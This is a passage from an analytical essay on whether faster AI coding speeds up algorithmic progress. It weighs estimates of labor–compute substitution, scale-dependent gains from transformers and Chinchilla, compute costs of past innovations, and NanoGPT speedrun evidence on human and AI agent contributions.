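Here x is the gain from extrapolating. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative, x is 1,000. If x is constant over time, its value doesn't affect the estimate of σ.

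The change of units alone can turn substitutes into complements. Suppose that at a hypothetical lab, wages stay the same, the price of computation falls to a tenth of its earlier level, staff grows tenfold, and research compute and training compute both grow 3,800-fold.

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | 10 times lower | 380 times higher |
| Units per employee | 380 times more | 10 times fewer |
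| Implied σ | 2.58 | 0.39 |

Both columns describe the same lab. The lab bought an enormous amount of compute as raw units became cheap, as it would if compute were a good substitute for labor. But when compute is measured in experiments, its price rose and the lab cut back surprisingly little, as it would if it couldn't do without experiments.

The real estimate is even lower than 0.39 because Whitfill and Wu didn't compare two dates in this way. They added training compute to the equation as a separate variable:

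ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + constant

They then took the coefficient on relative wages as σ. But research compute in their data is always a third of training compute, so the same series appears on both sides of the regression and cancels out, leaving only a relationship between wages and staff numbers. A coefficient near zero means that, at a given level of training compute, labs didn't employ fewer people when labor was relatively expensive, which is weak evidence that labor can't replace experiments.

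The number of near-frontier experiments also never changes in the data, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make their second estimate badly wrong. At OpenAI, the number has probably changed a lot. By Epoch AI's figures, the company's R&D compute budget would have paid for about 13 runs the size of GPT-4.5 in 2024 and about 23 in 2025, and GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other data and methods:

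| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, which overstates the similarity of the raw-compute version. With different compute prices, σ falls below 1. The estimate from 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with 1. The sample has only 27 observations, and the years listed for the four labs add up to only 25.

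Better algorithms are another reason to doubt the 2.58. They let a lab get more from each unit of computation, so the raw figures overstate the price of compute and understate how much of it labs acquired. Correcting for this changes price and quantity by the same factor, which pulls σ toward 1. If algorithms at the imaginary lab became 100 times as efficient, its σ would fall from 2.58 to 1.53. The correction doesn't change the near-frontier version as long as better algorithms help tests and final runs equally.

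Whitfill and Wu have an argument for counting experiments. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. However, any error in the training compute figures appears on both sides of that equation, which by itself pushes the estimate down. I think the study leaves σ about as uncertain as before, but it shows what the two camps disagree about.

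### A decade of growing compute

We have better evidence against one possibility, that labor and raw compute are strong complements. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), point out that the compute used in machine learning research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. Labor has grown much less; a commenter on Forethought's essay about compute bottlenecks estimates that frontier research labor has grown 1,000 to 10,000 times.

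If labor and raw compute were complements, labor should have become the limit long ago. Suppose σ is 0.7 and the two inputs were equally important in 2012. After the growth in compute since then, another 1% of compute would raise research output by only 0.02% to 0.06%, and a lab minimizing its costs would spend only 2% to 6% of its research budget on compute. But Anthropic probably spends more on research compute than on researchers.

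Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, found this argument compelling against the raw-compute version but weaker against the near-frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run has hardly grown and may have shrunk a little. He guesses that research labor has grown about tenfold over the past decade, after allowing for crowding and the lower quality of later hires. With σ = 0.7 and a fixed number of experiments, that would lower the exponent on labor from 0.5 to 0.28. More labor would still be useful, and 0.28 is within the range that Anthropic's accounts suggest.

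The history therefore counts against complements only if raw compute is the right unit.

Another commenter on Forethought's essay questioned its argument that near-frontier experiments can't be a bottleneck because the world now runs fewer of them. The commenter's objection was that individual labs may not be running fewer. A lab that goes from spending $1 million on a model to $100 million can still run 500 tests at a thousandth of the model's size for half the model's cost.

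### Estimates from other industries

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, people who expected a compute bottleneck often took their value of σ from estimates for other parts of the economy. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. If labor and compute start out equally important, a σ of 0.7 means unlimited labor could make algorithmic progress at most about 6 times faster. Davidson reports that economists' estimates in general imply limits between 2 and 100 times, but he finds any limit below 10 implausible.

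Forethought's essay gives several reasons why these estimates may not apply to AI research. Most of the estimates describe what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms invent production methods that make better use of whatever has become abundant, and estimates of σ tend to be higher. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize a lab in days or weeks. The estimates also come from places where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automating research could change it by a factor of thousands. And they cover only extra workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be 6 times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best.

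He also argues that a lab needs only one good way to improve its models. If large experiments are the bottleneck, the lab can put its extra labor into better tools for existing models, or into methods it can test in small experiments. A washing machine factory has fewer such alternatives.

These are strong objections to using the manufacturing figure for a lab staffed by millions of AI researchers. They matter much less for a coding speedup that raises labor uplift to 1.67x, because that is within the twofold range that the industrial studies cover. With the illustrative weights of 0.55 and 0.45, this uplift speeds up algorithmic progress 1.31x if σ is 0.7 and 1.32x if σ is 1.

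### A lab with very slow staff

Greenblatt and Lifland explore the effect of much larger changes in labor by imagining three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier lab, with 4,000 employees who have a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and they have only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class employees who have 50 years, to represent a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people.

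Greenblatt, the essay's main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a full year. If losing that much labor would slow progress so much, he argues, gaining a similar amount should speed it up about as much. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why the benefits of extra labor run out just above the level that today's labs happen to have.

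Complementary inputs are one explanation. With the illustrative weights and σ = 0.5, cutting labor to a tenth makes research 6 times slower, while raising it tenfold makes research only twice as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this explanation and give the example of a wheat farm, which would produce far less wheat with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times the water. They doubt that AI research is like this, because compute has grown ten-million-fold without one input becoming useless.

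A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, called that reply a straw man. The reader wrote that people who worry about bottlenecks mean near-frontier experiments, and the number of those didn't grow along with compute. If researchers had received all the new chips but could never run a test larger than AlexNet, there might well have been too few people to plan the tests.

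Greenblatt also asks us to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than we are but have the same computers. They could look at a lab like ours and conclude, just as confidently, that faster researchers wouldn't help much. Davidson answers that such aliens wouldn't ask for more compute, because they couldn't write enough code to use what they had. Researchers at real labs ask for more all the time, which suggests we are not in the aliens' position.

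Davidson isn't fully satisfied with this answer. Even slow aliens could use extra chips to search automatically through thousands of model designs, or to run every test at full scale. Evolution produced intelligence through trial and error on a vast scale, without any researchers. He considers the example of the aliens the best argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one.

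The thought experiment usefully exposes an assumption, but Greenblatt's figures of 10 and 20 are guesses. The scenario also changes far more than coding. AutomatedCorp's staff are better at choosing experiments as well as faster at writing them, whereas a coding tool might only speed up the writing.

### What other estimates assume

Several other estimates assume a Cobb–Douglas formula, which sets σ to 1 and leaves only the exponents to settle. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), which studies long-run growth across the whole field, uses an exponent of 0.8 on labor, so a labor uplift of 1.67x would speed up progress by 1.51x. Greenblatt has guessed that a lab with a fifth of the compute would progress about half as fast, which implies exponents of 0.43 on compute and 0.57 on labor. The same uplift would then speed up progress by 1.34x. An estimate for the whole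 field can easily overstate labor's contribution at a frontier lab, because most of the field's researchers never need to show that a method works at the largest scale.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model treats coding labor and experiment compute as complements. Together they determine how many experiments a lab can run, so compute becomes the limit once coding is fast, and further gains have to come mainly from research taste. This seems a sensible way to treat coding tools because it separates running more experiments from running better ones, though how strongly compute limits the number of experiments is still an assumption.

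Other recent models can't help determine whether research labor can replace compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates progress after AI has replaced every human researcher, with experiment compute held constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) omits bottlenecks in experiment compute.

Whitfill and Wu are themselves among the coauthors of Cunningham and colleagues, who call the four-lab findings inconclusive. The newer paper doesn't estimate σ. It asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labor or compute. This requires the product of three elasticities to exceed 1:

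- The response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort is about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, using the ECI as the measure of capability.
- The response of research effort to capability is almost unknown.

The product exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%. For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% per point.

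Even 9% is probably much too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated their gains. Also, with an exponent of one third on labor, a fourfold labor uplift produces only 1.59 times the research effort, which lowers the figure to about 3% per ECI point. At that rate, faster coding could still speed up progress, but the acceleration wouldn't sustain itself.

The result also depends on whether the past few years are a good guide to the future. The authors expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But if experiments limit research effort, the gain will eventually fall as AI labor increases, and nobody can predict when without knowing σ.

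### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that more analysis of the existing data will add little. In their own estimate, they used OpenAI's growth since late 2022 and set the exponent on compute at about two thirds, based on compute's share of spending. Their figures imply that doubling labor and compute together would eventually almost double algorithmic efficiency, while doubling labor alone would raise it by about 25%.

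They don't trust these numbers much. OpenAI borrows ideas from academics and other labs, so its own staff and chips account for only part of its progress. Researchers also have only an average rate of algorithmic progress, so it's hard to tell whether progress changed speed after labor or compute changed. And the formulas come from studies of whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year.

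Ho and Whitfill propose randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they improve their algorithms. They also want scaling experiments, which would test whether methods found in small training runs work in large ones. A third set of experiments would separate gains due to better data from gains due to better algorithms. They consider experiments the best next step but don't expect them to settle the debate, partly because only a few companies can afford a frontier-scale test.

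Cutting teams' compute would be a cheap way to learn about σ, because the lab wouldn't have to hire anyone. A team with its usual staff and a tenth of its usual compute has the same ratio of labor to compute as a lab with ten times the labor and its usual compute. Under the illustrative formula, the team would produce 20% of its normal output if σ is 0.5, 35% if σ is 1 and 48% if σ is 2. Those differences are large enough to detect with a reasonable number of teams.

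A lab could also test whether raw compute or near-frontier experiments are the right unit. It would give several teams the same staff and compute but ask some of them for methods that work in a training run ten times as large. The larger target should make little difference if raw compute is the right unit, but it should slow a team as much as losing nine tenths of its compute if near-frontier experiments are. The lab could then give half the teams much more AI coding help and see whether they learn to predict large runs from smaller tests. Better predictions would raise x, the gain from extrapolating that Whitfill and Wu held fixed.

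## The transformer and Chinchilla: gains that show only at large scale

Whether AI coders can find better training methods with small tests depends on how much of a method's benefit shows up in such tests. Small tests showed only a small part of the benefit of two of the most important methods of the past decade, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues made the estimate by comparing models released in different years, so it didn't identify the innovations responsible. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find them.

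They ran ablations on a modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, putting back one older component at a time, and calculated each newer component's compute multiplier at the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range, gave a multiplier of 1.87x. A newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) gave 1.67x, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x. Changing the learning rate schedule made almost no difference.

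The gains also overlapped. Four changes since 2017 would have given a 3.55x gain if their individual gains multiplied, but together they gave only 1.33x. An old component probably hurts a model more when the other parts don't suit it, so testing changes one at a time exaggerates their value. A lab that uses AI coders to find dozens of small improvements should expect a total gain much smaller than the product of the individual gains.

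The biggest change of the period was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and must store everything it needs in a memory of fixed size. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can look back at every earlier token directly. Yet in these tiny models, the switch and the later refinements together produced a gain of only 6x to 8x.

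Published estimates for innovations that are hard to test at this size contribute a further combined factor of less than 10: about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3x for better datasets, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. All the gains together come to about 60x, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

### Two curves with different slopes

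To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at eight sizes. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 11.2 million, and both got the same amount of tuning. They then fitted curves of the form

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. The exponent a sets the slope. For transformers it was 0.094, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the loss above the floor.

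The LSTM curve was flatter. An LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, but 26 times as much to reach 4.4. Those two gaps imply an exponent of roughly 0.066 for LSTMs, or a 14% reduction in loss for every tenfold increase in compute.

A difference of a few percentage points compounds into a very large one. Suppose c is the compute in a run divided by the compute in a lab's small test, and the loss above the floor is 2.00 × c^(−0.08) with the lab's old method and 2.05 × c^(−0.10) with its new one.

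| Compute, relative to the small test | Loss above the floor, old method | Loss above the floor, new method | Compute multiplier of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 0.73x |
| 100 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 2.3x |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 7.3x |
| 100 million | 0.46 | 0.32 | 73x |

In the third row, for example, the old method would need about 73,000 times the small test's compute to match what the new method achieves with 10,000 times.

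The curves cross at a little over three times the compute of the small test. Below that point the new method does worse, so a lab following Hugging Face's rule that a team can safely drop a change that hurts in a small test would drop it. The lab might instead keep a change worth 1.2x at every scale, which looks better in the test but is worth a sixth as much as the new method at 10,000 times the compute. Small tests can also overstate a change's value at scale, since the advantage of some optimizers shrinks as models grow.

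Even in the smallest models, the transformer beat every other innovation that Gundlach and colleagues tested. A small test would have ranked it first but given little idea of how much it would help at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to the largest training runs of 2023 and attributed a 725x gain to the switch to transformers, 3.7x to the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, and 2.6x to everything else, for a total of about 6,930x. A revision in November 2026 cut the total to 3,360x, with 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from innovations that depend on scale. Better data could account for much of the remaining gap to 22,000x.

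The revision halved the total, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, but the curves extend to more than 10^22. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and reports that the project was short of compute. The paper acknowledges that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

But the gains probably do grow with scale. A separate estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite puts the gain from transformers at 20x to 50x for runs of about 10^19 operations, compared with 6x in tiny models. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence for a bias toward large scales conclusive, while Epoch AI's essay gives it a lot of weight but doesn't call it conclusive.

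### How Chinchilla corrected a costly rule

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A lab with a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, a lab with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow equally, by 10 times each in this example. The newer rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to demonstrate it.

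At the scale where Kaplan and colleagues ran their tests, the two rules perform almost equally well, so following the wrong one wasted very little compute. At larger scales, models built with the older rule get far too little training text, and the waste grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching rules improved compute efficiency by 3.7x at the 2023 frontier and by nearly 10x by 2025.

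Byrnes (2026) suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the correction took so long because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Compute therefore seems to have limited this research.

Later work traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models, but also to leaving some parameters out of the count and to using the same warm-up period (in which the learning rate gradually rises) for every run. A careful check could have fixed the last two without many more chips. If AI coders make such checks easy, labs may catch the next mistake of this kind sooner.

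### Can small tests reveal the slope?

Tests at several model sizes can distinguish a steep curve from a flat one, which a single small test can't do. Gundlach and colleagues detected the difference between LSTMs and transformers using models with fewer than 30 million parameters. AI coders could run a similar series of tests for hundreds of ideas.

But Kaplan and colleagues also ran tests at several sizes, and they extrapolated to the wrong rule. Extrapolation works only if the slope stays the same far beyond the tested range, and checking that takes compute.

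Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that larger runs make good ideas easier to recognize. If nobody had invented the transformer until today, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100x, compared with 1,000x for a well-built one. A lab with more compute therefore needs less research taste to see that an idea works.

This also reduces what a lab gains by finding an idea early. Suppose an idea is worth 3x at today's scale and 100x at the scale expected in a few years. A lab that finds it today gets only the 3x until it has the compute that makes the idea worth 100x. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only up to a ceiling set by its training compute. A sudden leap in algorithms would then be mostly useless until the lab had more chips, much as extra labor is useless without more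 experiments when σ is near 0.

### How much of past progress came from more compute

Forethought uses the original figures from Gundlach and colleagues to separate the effect of new ideas from that of growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency at the frontier rose 21,400x relative to an LSTM, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the same innovations would have raised efficiency only 155x, doubling it about every 13 months.

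On these numbers, growing compute accounts for a little under half of measured algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. If a coding speedup let researchers find ideas 1.32x faster, measured algorithmic progress would be only 1.17x faster, because the rest depends on how quickly the lab adds chips. If algorithms account for half of the growth in effective compute, overall progress would be 1.09x faster instead of 1.16x.

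This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because a faster search might find the next transformer earlier, and growing compute would then amplify its gains. Forethought also notes that larger training runs may make new kinds of ideas possible, so the 13-month figure could be too high or too low for the future.

But the calculation may also be too generous, because most of the 155x still comes from the single switch to transformers. Forethought thinks the original paper understates how much progress depends on scale. The paper treats mixture-of-experts models as a 2x gain at any size, while two other studies estimate gains of 7x at 10^22 operations and 20x at 10^20, which keep growing as scale increases.

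Measured efficiency growth depends just as much on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers with no new ideas added. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, assuming mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2x efficiency gain.

Labs can therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in years when their researchers discover nothing. To show that AI coders have sped up the search for better methods, a lab would have to compare old and new methods at the same training compute, ideally at more than one scale.

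### Ideas that took little compute to find

A catalog by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, makes the case for small experiments look stronger. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. Barnett listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one from the paper that introduced it.

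Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half under a separate cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically, especially since researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully.

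The transformer is the most striking example. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations for all the experiments in their paper and trained every model on one machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla experiments used about 10^23 operations, or about 2,600 times as many.

More recent innovations look much more like Chinchilla in the compute they required. Excluding those that took negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew 2.53x a year, doubling about every nine months, while hardware capacity grew 2.14x a year. Seven of the catalog's eight innovations from 2024 took at least 6.6 × 10^22 operations. The innovations that took few operations are mostly older or are ways to perform the same calculations faster.

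Even so, the largest training runs grew faster still, at about 4.2x a year. If Barnett's trends continue, a typical innovation of the compute-heavy kind will take 10^24 operations in 2028, or about a month on 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. A frontier lab would have enough compute for many experiments of that size at once, so labor to design and run them would still be valuable.

The catalog includes only published experiments on ideas that worked, a serious gap that Barnett acknowledges. It leaves out failed attempts and most of the later tests that showed whether an idea held up at scale, and these may well use most of the compute. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on development as on final runs in 2024, which is consistent with that.

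Barnett's findings are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. A few people with eight chips could invent the transformer, but they couldn't learn from those chips how much it would improve a model a thousand times larger. Faster coding helps most with the inventing. It should also help with the nine innovations that took negligible compute, because most of them were new ways to spread a training run across many chips. These take a lot of engineering and only a brief test, though the test can require hundreds of chips at once.

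### What "algorithmic progress" leaves out

In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000x figure, doubts that new algorithms explain most of the progress he measured. At 10x a year, his best guess for the current pace, efficiency would have grown about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data explains much of the efficiency gain, along with the growing value of older innovations.

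Beren Millidge, in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, goes further and calls the term "algorithmic progress" misleading, because people use it for any progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares the changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the changes in public datasets over a similar period, from text linked on Reddit to heavily filtered collections. On what the essay calls a naive reading, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from the data.

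Byrnes, who says he is no expert on training language models, reaches a similar view. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla, better learning algorithms have added less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this estimate against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold drop comes from combining 8x from better data, 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from faster code.

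He also thinks some estimates count the same gain twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and the share of their peak speed that it can use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers raise that share back to 60%, they might call that a 1.5x compute multiplier. But anyone who already counts all the new chips as extra compute shouldn't also count this fix as algorithmic progress. Faster coding could help a lot with such fixes, but the gains are limited because a lab can't use more than 100% of its chips' peak speed.

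If better data drives most of the progress, labor may matter more than the history of the transformer suggests. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by old innovations benefiting from scale. He thinks limits on training compute may slow improvements in data less than improvements in algorithms.

Coding tools can speed up some of this work, such as writing filters and generating synthetic text, but they help less where labs pay human experts to write examples. Small tests of data can also mislead. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering improves small training runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

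## The NanoGPT speedrun: progress with little compute

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, the same number as the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Record attempts run on eight H100 chips. Contestants may change the model's design, the optimizer, the training settings and the software that runs on the chips.

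The contest builds on a 2024 project by Andrej Karpathy that trained this model in 45 minutes, according to the forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Contestants cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 1.43 minutes by March 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, a 1.43-minute run costs about 40 cents. Hugging Face's standard ablation takes a day and a half on the same number of chips. The speedrun therefore comes close to showing what labor can achieve when tests cost almost nothing.

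### Catching up, then inventing

In April 2026, METR classified the contest's first 77 records by where their ideas came from. The records came from 36 contributors and together made training 31 times faster. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas adapted with significant changes made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented within the speedrun made it 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply, so on a logarithmic scale inventions produced about a seventh of the speedup.

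The first 20 records mostly applied published research. One of them made training 30% faster, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming a model's attention. Only one of the 20, the Muon optimizer, was an invention. A third of the records since January 2025 were inventions. Contestants had largely caught up with the published research and had to find more of their own ideas, as researchers at a frontier lab do.

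Progress then became much more expensive. In a July 2026 follow-up, METR estimated the labor behind each record, valuing it at $150 an hour. Up to about the 19th record, a 1% speedup cost around $200. Since then it has cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work. Invented ideas took roughly eight times as much work per 1% as imported ones.

But the cost has not risen any further since early 2025. METR describes this with a standard model of research:

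growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

Here A is training speed, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly further gains become harder to find. Training speed roughly doubled while the labor needed for a 1% gain stayed the same, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

METR estimates that the whole contest up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours of work, less than one person working full-time for a year. Even so, contestants have made training about 1.9x faster each year since January 2025. That is slower than algorithmic progress at the frontier, which Anson Ho guesses is 10x a year, but contestants can't improve the training data, which may be the source of much of the progress at labs.

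METR's estimates of the hours spent on each record are rough. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, and had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates correlated only weakly with the contributors' answers and were 37% too low in total, so METR multiplied them all by 1.58. METR also left out about 500 hours that one of the contributors spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours add 28 to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. A 1% speedup could easily take twice as many hours as METR estimated.

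### Short of ideas

The two contributors set 25 records between them, and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all of their records. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If their other records took as long as the six covered in the interviews, labor made up a little over 90% of their costs.

The cost-share argument would then give an exponent on labor above 0.9, compared with 0.22 to 0.53 for Anthropic. With that exponent, a labor uplift of 1.67x would make progress about 1.6x faster.

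That uplift is hard to get from faster coding. Contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and that the successful ones were usually quick to implement. One record, a 1.3% improvement, was a one-line change. Another took 25 hours, about 20 of them spent studying the model's behavior to find something worth fixing. If coding takes a fifth of the time instead of half, making it five times faster gives a labor uplift of only 1.19x.

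AI coders might help more by letting people try more ideas. One contributor tried about 30 ideas in three days, and the only one that worked made training 3.1% faster. Later gains can be even harder to find. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, May 2026) describes how three Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before they cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds.

### Agents working alone

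By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but they looked much like recent human contributions. Nobody disclosed how many failed attempts came before the ideas or how closely people had guided the agents.

METR's July follow-up proposes comparing agents with people by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as people spending the same amount. Agents achieve more than people below that budget and less above it. The measure assumes that agents make quick gains at first but run out of ideas sooner than people do. An agent's budget includes the cost of both its experiments and running the AI model.

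METR tested six models on budgets of up to about $10,000, giving each agent 32 H100s and a starting point of 85.56 seconds. The apparent gains from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. METR estimates that people can achieve a 1% speedup for $2,500, so they could have matched Opus 4.8's gain for $3,750.

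The horizons depend heavily on that estimate:

| Assumed cost of a 1% speedup by people | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If METR has underestimated the time people spend thinking, agents are more competitive than its main result suggests.

The agents' spending is more informative than the exact horizons. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, but less than a tenth of the two human contributors' costs. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. METR thinks a more efficient setup would make the agents cheaper but probably wouldn't help them find larger speedups.

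The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". Changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's were good enough to accept. The rest included tricks of little use elsewhere, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target loss. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that loads training data, an idea the agent got from measuring how long each step took.

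Prime Intellect, a company that has sponsored compute for the speedrun, reached a similar conclusion after about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest where only the optimizer can change. Its agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

These agents could write and run far more experiments than a person, but this helped them surprisingly little. That is evidence against the view that most of a coding speedup turns into faster algorithmic progress, because the experiments needed little compute and the agents had plenty of chips.

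METR's result is limited evidence because it covers only agents working alone, and a person with good ideas might get much more out of the same tools. The models are also improving quickly. GPT-5 achieved nothing, while GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300.

### Muon in larger models

Muon is the best case for checking whether the speedrun's gains survive in larger models, because several labs have adopted it.

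AdamW, the usual optimizer, works out the change to each parameter separately at every training step. Muon instead treats the changes for a layer as a matrix G, which it can write as

G = U × Σ × Vᵀ

U and V contain directions in which the layer could change, and Σ contains the strength of each one. A few directions usually dominate. Muon uses U × Vᵀ as the update, which gives every direction the same strength, so the layer also learns from the weaker ones. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

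*Muon* (Jordan, Jin et al., 2024) reports that the optimizer improved the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35. This improvement could account for more than half of the 1.6x that METR attributes to invented ideas.

Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, soon tried Muon on larger models. Liu, Su and colleagues found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that the original version lost some of its advantage with larger models and more text, partly because some parameters grew too large. They added weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and adjusted the size of each update to the shape of its matrix. In models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, the new version needed 52% of the compute that AdamW did, a compute multiplier of 1.9x.

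Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, and a variant of Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. NVIDIA lists Z.ai's GLM-5 as another leading open model trained with Muon.

An independent test was much less favorable to Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care. The advantage of the best optimizers, including Muon, over AdamW fell from about 1.4x at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the model trained with Muon did no better than the AdamW model on standard benchmarks. Curves fitted to these runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

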